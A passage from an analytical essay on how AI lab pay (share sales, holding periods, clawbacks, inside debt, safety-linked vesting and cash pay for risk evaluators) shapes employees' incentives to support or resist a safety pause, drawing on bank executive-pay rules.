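No published survey or vote shows whether cash makes lab employees freer to object, leave or accept a pause. The 2026 letter comes closest, but its signatories asked for the ability to slow AI development later, and they disagreed about using it. One signatory, Luke Bennett of Anthropic, wrote that there was "nothing to lose from collectively slowing down". Another, Dylan Moore of OpenAI, wanted the United States to keep its lead and not slow down while competitors advanced. A third, Danny Sawyer of Google, warned that deliberate pacing could do more harm than good if done carelessly.

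A slowdown that binds every lab would also probably cost each company less than pausing alone, because rivals couldn't use the time to take its customers. In the formula, *c* would be smaller. An employee could therefore support an international slowdown and still resist a pause at her own lab, even if she had kept all her shares.

Anthropic's decision in November 2026 to delay training its next model is not a good test either. Its shares rose that day, so staff who had kept their stock didn't have to choose between the pause and their wealth. A better test would compare staff who had sold shares with teammates who hadn't, when a pause was likely to lower the share price.

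### What a lab loses if cautious staff leave

If cash makes cautious people leave first, a lab could become less safe even though those who left were freer to speak. Their replacements would probably have little vested equity and no money from sales, so they would have more to lose by objecting. An evaluator who leaves also gives up her chance to stop a dangerous release from inside.

Some cautious people move to another lab. Leike, William Saunders and Daniel Ziegler all left OpenAI and signed the 2026 letter as Anthropic employees. Saunders and Ziegler had also signed the 2024 open letter. Their moves may have made Anthropic more careful, but they also left OpenAI with fewer cautious people. If the next serious accident is most likely to happen at the least careful lab, such moves could increase the overall danger.

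Leaving gives critics a bigger audience. Coxon's resignation post got more than 115 million views on X within about a day. Since leaving OpenAI, Kokotajlo has worked on *AI 2027* and *Plan A*, two projects about possible futures for AI, and he could hardly have published so freely as an employee.

Public criticism is less useful if critics can't reveal what they know. Sherwood News noted that Kokotajlo's only specific complaint in a June 2024 newspaper article was that, according to some employees, Microsoft had released a version of GPT-4 without proper testing. Microsoft denied it. The signatories of that month's letter blamed confidentiality agreements for how little they could disclose. Former employees also see no new test results, so their knowledge soon goes out of date.

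Someone who leaves a lab wealthy can pay for safety work outside it as well as do it. $10 million would employ ten safety researchers for four years at $250,000 each per year. These researchers could study published models and propose better tests, but they couldn't normally examine a model before its release or refuse to approve it.

How much harm a departure does depends on what the employee could do inside the lab. An evaluator who can delay a release has influence that is hard to replace from outside, so her resignation probably does more harm than her later criticism or donations can make up for. A researcher whose managers ignore her warnings gives up much less influence by leaving.

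Cash can also help staff who stay. If managers know that five of their best evaluators can afford to resign, they have a stronger reason to take those evaluators' warnings seriously. This works only while the managers want to keep them, and managers who see evaluators as an obstacle might be glad that they can afford to leave.

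## Pay rules that would tie staff to later outcomes or remove their stake

A lab worried about the effects of early share sales could keep staff financially exposed for longer, so that they still lose money if a decision goes wrong years later. Or it could remove their stake in the decision, so that neither an accident nor a pause changes their wealth.

Most of the rules in this table come from debates about executive pay, especially at banks after 2008. The last column covers only what AI labs are publicly known to do.

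| Rule | How it works | Use at AI labs |
|---|---|---|
| Long holding period | Staff can't sell vested shares for years, even if they leave | Proposal only, though Anthropic's founders have a lock-up of up to a year |
| Deferral and clawback | The company pays part of each award later, and can cancel or recover it | Required at UK banks; no known version for AI safety failures |
| Debt-like pay | The company promises a fixed sum years ahead, which it may be unable to pay if it goes bankrupt | Proposal only |
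| Safety-linked vesting | Shares vest only if the lab meets safety conditions | Proposal only |
| Cash for risk evaluators | Staff who judge whether models are safe receive no equity | Proposal only |
| Automatic sale schedule | Shares sell on dates fixed in advance | In part, through Anthropic's compulsory sale plans |
| Decision-makers without shares | People with no financial interest hold some of the power | In part, through Anthropic's trustees |

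A good pay rule would still have an effect when harm appears late, and wouldn't punish staff for a justified pause. It would also have to stop them from hedging with side bets that pay out if their shares fall. Someone would have to judge how each decision turned out, and the rule couldn't drive away too many recruits.

### Holding periods that outlast the job

Bebchuk and Fried (2009), in *Paying for Long-Term Performance*, proposed that executives wait a fixed time after their shares vest, perhaps ten years, before they can sell them. Executives who left would keep their vested shares but couldn't sell them any sooner.

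Suppose the employee with $40 million of vested shares had $10 million vest each year from 2023 to 2026. Under a ten-year rule, he could sell the first block in 2033 and the last in 2036. If a model he helped approve in 2026 caused an accident in late 2034 that halved the share price, he would still hold $20 million of shares and lose $10 million. If he had sold $30 million in 2026 instead, he would lose at most $5 million. In either case, he might lose nothing from an accident in 2038, because he could have sold all his shares by then.

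The rule's effect on his view of a pause depends on whether the share price recovers. If a pause permanently cost the lab 20% of its value, he would lose $8 million, four times as much as if he had sold $30 million first. If the price fell by 20% and recovered within five years, he would lose nothing, because he couldn't have sold while it was low. A long holding period therefore protects him from losses when investors misjudge a pause, but not when the lab permanently loses customers to a rival.

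Bhagat and Romano, in *Reforming Financial Executives' Compensation for the Long-term*, would bar bank executives from selling most of their shares until two to four years after their last day. They chose two years as the minimum because manipulated earnings tend to unravel within one or two years. Executives could receive 10% to 15% of each year's award early, which for our employee would be $4 million to $6 million.

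This could tempt the most successful people to leave so they can sell sooner, as could Goldman Sachs's rule that executives hold shares until retirement. Bhagat and Romano think such departures are unlikely, partly because a reputation for leaving early would hurt a manager's career. That reason is weaker at AI labs, where well-known researchers have moved to rivals and kept their reputations. A fixed sale date avoids the problem because resigning doesn't let anyone sell sooner.

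If staff could sell each block of shares after a fixed date, long-serving staff could still sell an old block every year, as they could at Lehman and Bear Stearns. *Paying For Long-Term Performance* (Bebchuk and Fried, 2010), the published version of the proposal, therefore adds a limit on how much of their total holdings executives can sell.

#### Hedging and control

Executives have often escaped this kind of exposure by hedging. Bebchuk and Fried cite a study that found more than 1,000 insiders at US companies hedged their shares between 1996 and 2006, typically covering about 30% of what they owned. They would ban hedging and have the company hold a retired executive's shares in escrow, releasing them only after he signs a statement that he has not hedged.

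An employee barred from betting against his own company could still bet against a basket of AI stocks. Bhagat and Romano would require board approval for such trades. The bet would protect him from an industry-wide crash but not from an accident that hurt only his own lab, so he would keep some incentive to prevent such an accident.

OpenAI used its control over share sales to press departing staff into silence, and a ten-year escrow rule would give an AI lab that kind of power for much longer. To prevent abuse, the contract would have to release the shares automatically and give the company no say in who may sell.

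#### The cost in recruits

Staff would probably want more pay for accepting so much risk. Bhagat and Romano suggest granting them extra restricted shares, but at a lab this would also increase how much they lose from a pause. A researcher with an offer from Meta, where she could sell her shares as they vested, might not wait until 2036 however much extra stock she was offered.

The rule would do little if it covered only the top executives. In 2006, Merrill Lynch made its leaders hold stock for four years, and the bank still had massive losses. Bhagat and Romano would include traders and anyone else whose decisions could cause the firm to fail. At a lab, that group would include the people who train the largest models and those who approve their release.

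### Deferred pay and clawback

UK banks can take money away from a person who caused harm even if the share price hasn't fallen. The Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA), the Bank of England's bank supervisor, makes them defer part of the bonuses of staff who can expose the bank to serious risk. Since October 2025, the minimum deferral period has been four years, according to the PRA's *Remuneration Reform* (2025). It had been seven years for some senior managers. The new rules became compulsory in January 2026 for banks whose performance year is the calendar year, according to the law firm A&O Shearman.

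For these staff, a bank must defer 40% of the first £660,000 of a bonus and 60% of anything above that. On a £1 million bonus, it would hold back £468,000. The bank can reduce or cancel a deferred amount before it vests, which is called malus. Clawback means recovering money the person has already received.

Suppose a lab had awarded our employee $10 million of stock a year for four years under these rules. It would have deferred about $5.8 million of each award and released that sum in equal parts over the next four years. Just after the fourth award, about $14.5 million would still be deferred. If the lab then found that he had hidden a dangerous flaw, it could cancel that amount without having to recover any money from him.

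#### How late the rule can reach

The PRA chose four years partly because of its own data on how long bad decisions at banks take to surface. In recent years, fewer than half of adverse outcomes came to light within three years and 70% within four, which leaves 30% that appeared after the new minimum period.

Clawback goes further because it lets an employer recover pay that staff have already received. An earlier Bank of England policy made bonuses subject to malus and clawback for seven years from the award, and CMS Law-Now (2015) reported that regulators would extend this to ten years in some cases. But a bank may struggle to recover money that a person has spent, and a lab would face the same problem with staff who had given their shares to donor-advised funds.

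#### Who decides that someone was at fault

The company usually makes the decision, and a lab may not want to admit that its safety process failed. An admission could help anyone suing it. Managers could also blame a junior tester for a release they pushed through themselves.

The PRA expects banks to freeze an employee's awards while they investigate him, so they can still withhold the money. At a lab, the same rule could make staff slower to report their own mistakes. The lab could reduce that problem by promising not to cancel the pay of anyone who promptly reports an honest error.

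A lab could defer pay in cash rather than shares, so that staff would lose money for hiding a flaw but not for recommending a delay. UK banks, by contrast, must pay at least half of a bonus in shares or similar instruments, which lose value if the share price falls. Staff would also find it hard to hedge against losing the deferred cash, since few people would insure them against their own misconduct.

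Companies may respond to tougher rules by changing how they pay people. Bhagat and Romano cite evidence that after a 2002 US law introduced clawbacks, companies raised fixed salaries and cut incentive pay. US law now requires listed companies to have a policy for clawing back executives' pay if the company restates its accounts. This requirement now applies to Anthropic, but a model could cause great damage without the company having to restate its accounts.

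### Pay that works like a loan to the lab

A company can promise to pay an employee a fixed sum in, say, 2036. If the company goes bankrupt first, the employee has to claim the money alongside its other creditors and may get only part of it. Economists call this kind of promise inside debt. The most common examples are executive pensions and deferred salary.

This table compares three forms in which our employee could hold $40 million. We assume that a pause cuts the share price by 20% without threatening the lab's survival, and that creditors recover 30% of what they are owed if the lab goes bankrupt. The last column shows how many percentage points the pause would have to take off the chance of a ruinous accident for him to break even.

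| What he holds | Loss from the pause | Loss if an accident bankrupts the lab | Chance the pause must remove |
|---|---|---|---|
| $40 million of shares | $8 million | $40 million | 20% |
| $10 million of shares, $30 million of cash | $2 million | $10 million | 20% |
| $10 million of shares, $30 million of debt | $2 million | $31 million | About 6.5% |

Selling shares for cash shrinks the losses from a pause and from a bankruptcy equally, so the break-even point stays at 20%. Exchanging shares for debt shrinks the loss from a pause but leaves most of the loss from a bankruptcy, so it is better suited than a sale to making someone favour caution.

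Debt can also give staff a reason to avoid accidents larger than the one that would wipe out shareholders. Edmans and Liu (2011), in *Inside Debt*, stress that the value of debt depends on how much the company is worth in bankruptcy, as well as on whether it goes bankrupt. Suppose a failed lab has $1 trillion of assets, which accident victims and other creditors share in proportion to their claims. If claims total $1.5 trillion, our employee recovers $20 million of the $30 million he is owed, but if they total $5 trillion, he recovers only $6 million.

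#### Why debt may not work well at a lab

The advantage exists only if bankruptcy is a real possibility. Anthropic has so much cash since its IPO that its promise to pay an employee later is currently almost as safe as a bank deposit. An accident that halved the share price might not affect that promise. But if a pause lasted so long that the lab couldn't pay for its computing, an employee who was owed money by the lab would have a strong reason to oppose the pause.

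Some evidence suggests that inside debt makes executives more careful. Sundaram and Yermack (2005) found that chief executives with high debt-based incentives managed their companies conservatively to reduce the risk of default. But CLS Blue Sky Blog's *The Hidden Nature of Executive Retirement Pay* (2014) objects that earlier researchers had never tested whether retirement benefits leave managers exposed after they retire. Some plans have money set aside to pay the benefits, and executives can sometimes withdraw deferred pay early or invest it in shares, according to *Inside Debt and the Design of Corporate Debt Contracts*. A lab would have to ban setting money aside, early withdrawals and investment in shares for the debt to have its intended effect.

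Recruits may dislike a promised payment that can't grow, especially from a company whose shares have risen as fast as Anthropic's. Edmans and Liu also conclude that managers should usually hold relatively more equity than debt, because equity rewards effort. Bhagat and Romano add that debt of this kind is hard to value, since most of it rarely trades. These drawbacks might be acceptable for a handful of executives, but probably not for thousands of engineers.

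### Vesting that depends on safety

A lab could also reward safety directly by letting some shares vest only if it met certain safety conditions. But it's hard to choose conditions that staff can meet only by making the lab safer. If shares vested only in a year without a reported accident, staff would have a reason not to report one. If they vested when a model passed its safety tests, staff would have a reason to make the tests easier.

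Executives at banks that the US government rescued in 2008 couldn't cash out restricted stock until their bank had repaid the government. Bebchuk and Fried warned that this gave executives a personal reason to repay even if doing so left the bank with too little capital.

Pay conditions based on conduct are harder to game than those based on results. Shares could vest if the lab finished the tests it had promised, fixed serious flaws by a deadline and stopped when its own policy required it to. An outside body would have to check this, because managers who own shares would otherwise be judging their own compliance. UK banks have such a body in the Prudential Regulation Authority (PRA). According to the Bank of England's *PRA and FCA announce changes to banker bonuses for 2025*, banks setting bonuses should now consider how senior managers performed against the PRA's supervisory priorities.

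The conditional part would have to be large. Suppose $4 million of our employee's $40 million depended on the lab obeying its own rule for when to pause. Ignoring the rule would cost him $4 million, but obeying it would cost him $8 million if the pause cut the share price by 20%. He would have a financial reason to obey only if more than a fifth of his stake depended on the lab following the rule. If he had already sold $30 million of shares and kept $10 million, the pause would cost him only $2 million, so a conditional $4 million would be more than enough.

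Harm that appears after the shares vest wouldn't affect an employee unless the lab added a clawback. Later vesting would cover more of that harm, but it would also give staff who fear dismissal more reason to stay quiet.

### Cash pay for risk evaluators

Scholl's *Pay Risk Evaluators in Cash, Not Equity* proposes this pay rule to remove evaluators' conflict of interest. One reader replied that the idea looked easy to implement, so it would be obvious whether labs had done it.

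Cash pay does well on most of the tests. An evaluator without shares loses no equity if she recommends a pause, and nobody has to judge later whether she was right. She has nothing to hedge, though the lab would need to stop her from buying its shares on the stock exchange. But she loses no money if a model she approved causes an accident years later. The lab could partly fix this by deferring some of her cash and cancelling it if she hid a flaw.

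#### Cost

Some people who replied to Scholl argued that labs couldn't afford to replace equity with cash. Suppose an evaluator earns $900,000 a year, two thirds of it in equity. Replacing that equity for 100 evaluators would cost $60 million a year in cash, less than 0.4% of Anthropic's revenue in the first half of 2026. For 1,000 technical staff at the same pay, it would cost $600 million a year, which is expensive but possible for a company of Anthropic's size.

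Labs may find it harder to persuade evaluators to accept cash instead of equity than to pay for the arrangement. Anthropic equity worth $600,000 in March 2025 was worth about $8.9 million at the IPO price, while an evaluator paid in cash would still have had $600,000. Good candidates might choose a job building models instead. Those who accepted might be less optimistic about the lab's prospects than their colleagues, which could help them look for danger.

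#### Separation from colleagues

Colleagues might give less weight to a warning from an evaluator who loses no money by giving it, and they might treat staff who are paid differently as a rival "AI safety" camp. One answer is that a lab should act on an estimate of the danger regardless of how loyal or self-sacrificing the person who made it appears. A well-run lab would do this, but a badly run one might ignore the warning.

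Labs may get the same independence by using outside evaluators. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic has said it will accept embedded evaluators. If another organisation pays them and bars them from owning AI shares, they have no financial stake in a release. They still depend on the lab for access, so they may hesitate to annoy it.

#### Moving between roles

Labs don't always have a clear group of risk evaluators. A researcher might design a dangerous-capability test in March and train a new model in June. Senior managers also make many of the final decisions. If moving into evaluation meant giving up equity, fewer people who had recently built models would do it.

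Paying someone in cash also doesn't remove the shares he already has. If our employee became head of risk evaluation with $40 million of stock, a pause could still cost him $8 million. To remove that stake, he would need to sell all his shares. A $30 million cap on sales would leave him with $10 million of stock, and a ten-year holding period would stop him from selling any, so the lab would have to exempt him from both. It might also require him to stay in the job for a few years, so that people don't become evaluators just to cash out.

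An evaluator about to move back to a job paid in equity could have the opposite incentive, to raise an alarm just before her share grant. Companies often fix the dollar value of a grant, so a lower share price on the grant date gives the employee more shares. Bebchuk and Fried describe how this can tempt executives to push the price down. The lab could remove this incentive by promising the evaluator a fixed number of shares in advance.

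### Sale schedules that staff cannot change

A lab can let staff keep shares but not choose when to sell them. Under what Bebchuk and Fried call a "hands-off" arrangement, the company grants equity with a fixed schedule for selling it gradually. In 2007, the telecoms company Level 3 Communications adopted a plan like this for executives' options.

Anthropic's compulsory sale plans are looser, because employees set them up after they receive the shares. Executives have also traditionally been able to cancel such plans if they learned good news. In a study covering more than 1,200 companies up to January 2006, executives with preset plans were more likely to sell on valuable inside information than executives without them. The SEC has since tightened the rules, so the finding may not apply to Anthropic's plans.

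Private labs can't spread sales over many months as easily, because they hold tender offers only occasionally. They could adapt another idea from Bebchuk and Fried, in which the company buys an executive's shares at the current price and later adjusts the payment to the average price over the following months. Suppose our employee sold $10 million of shares in a buyback with a one-year adjustment. If the average price over that year was 30% lower because of a flaw he had kept quiet about, he would owe the company $3 million. A private lab has no daily share price, so it would have to base the adjustment on its next funding round or an independent valuation.

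These schedules hurt recruiting little, since staff still get their money. They also reduce the reward for hiding bad news until after a sale. But they do nothing about harm that appears after employees have sold their shares, and a pause still lowers the value of any shares they have left.

### Decision-makers without shares

Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, which elects most of the board, gives some power to people who own no shares. Anthropic says it intends the trustees to be "financially disinterested". They would lose no money from a pause and have nothing to sell before bad news.

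The trustees don't decide whether to release a model. They also can't dismiss the chief executive directly and must act through the directors they choose, according to NDTV Profit's *Can An AI Trust Fire The CEO?*. Those directors may have their own stake, since the first share release in Anthropic's lock-up covered non-founder directors as well as staff. The board's safety and risk committee consists of Vas Narasimhan, who runs the drug company Novartis, and Chris Liddell, a former White House official (KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*).

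People without a stake also need enough knowledge to recognise a dangerous model. The trust's chair, Neil "Buddy" Shah, is a global health leader, and Mowshowitz thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety. Trustees who rely on managers for information may learn of a problem only after people with billions of dollars at stake have decided how to describe it.

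Decision-makers with no financial stake can also give in to pressure from people who have one. OpenAI's directors had no duty to increase profits, but in 2023 they reversed Altman's dismissal under pressure from Microsoft, venture capitalists and staff with equity, as TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes* describes. Anthropic's trustees might also have to give in if Mowshowitz is right that the founders and employees can overrule them.

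Removing a person's shares takes away one reason to resist a pause, but others remain. Altman says he owns no shares in OpenAI, but a chief executive without shares can still want to beat a rival, keep his job or be the first to build something historic.
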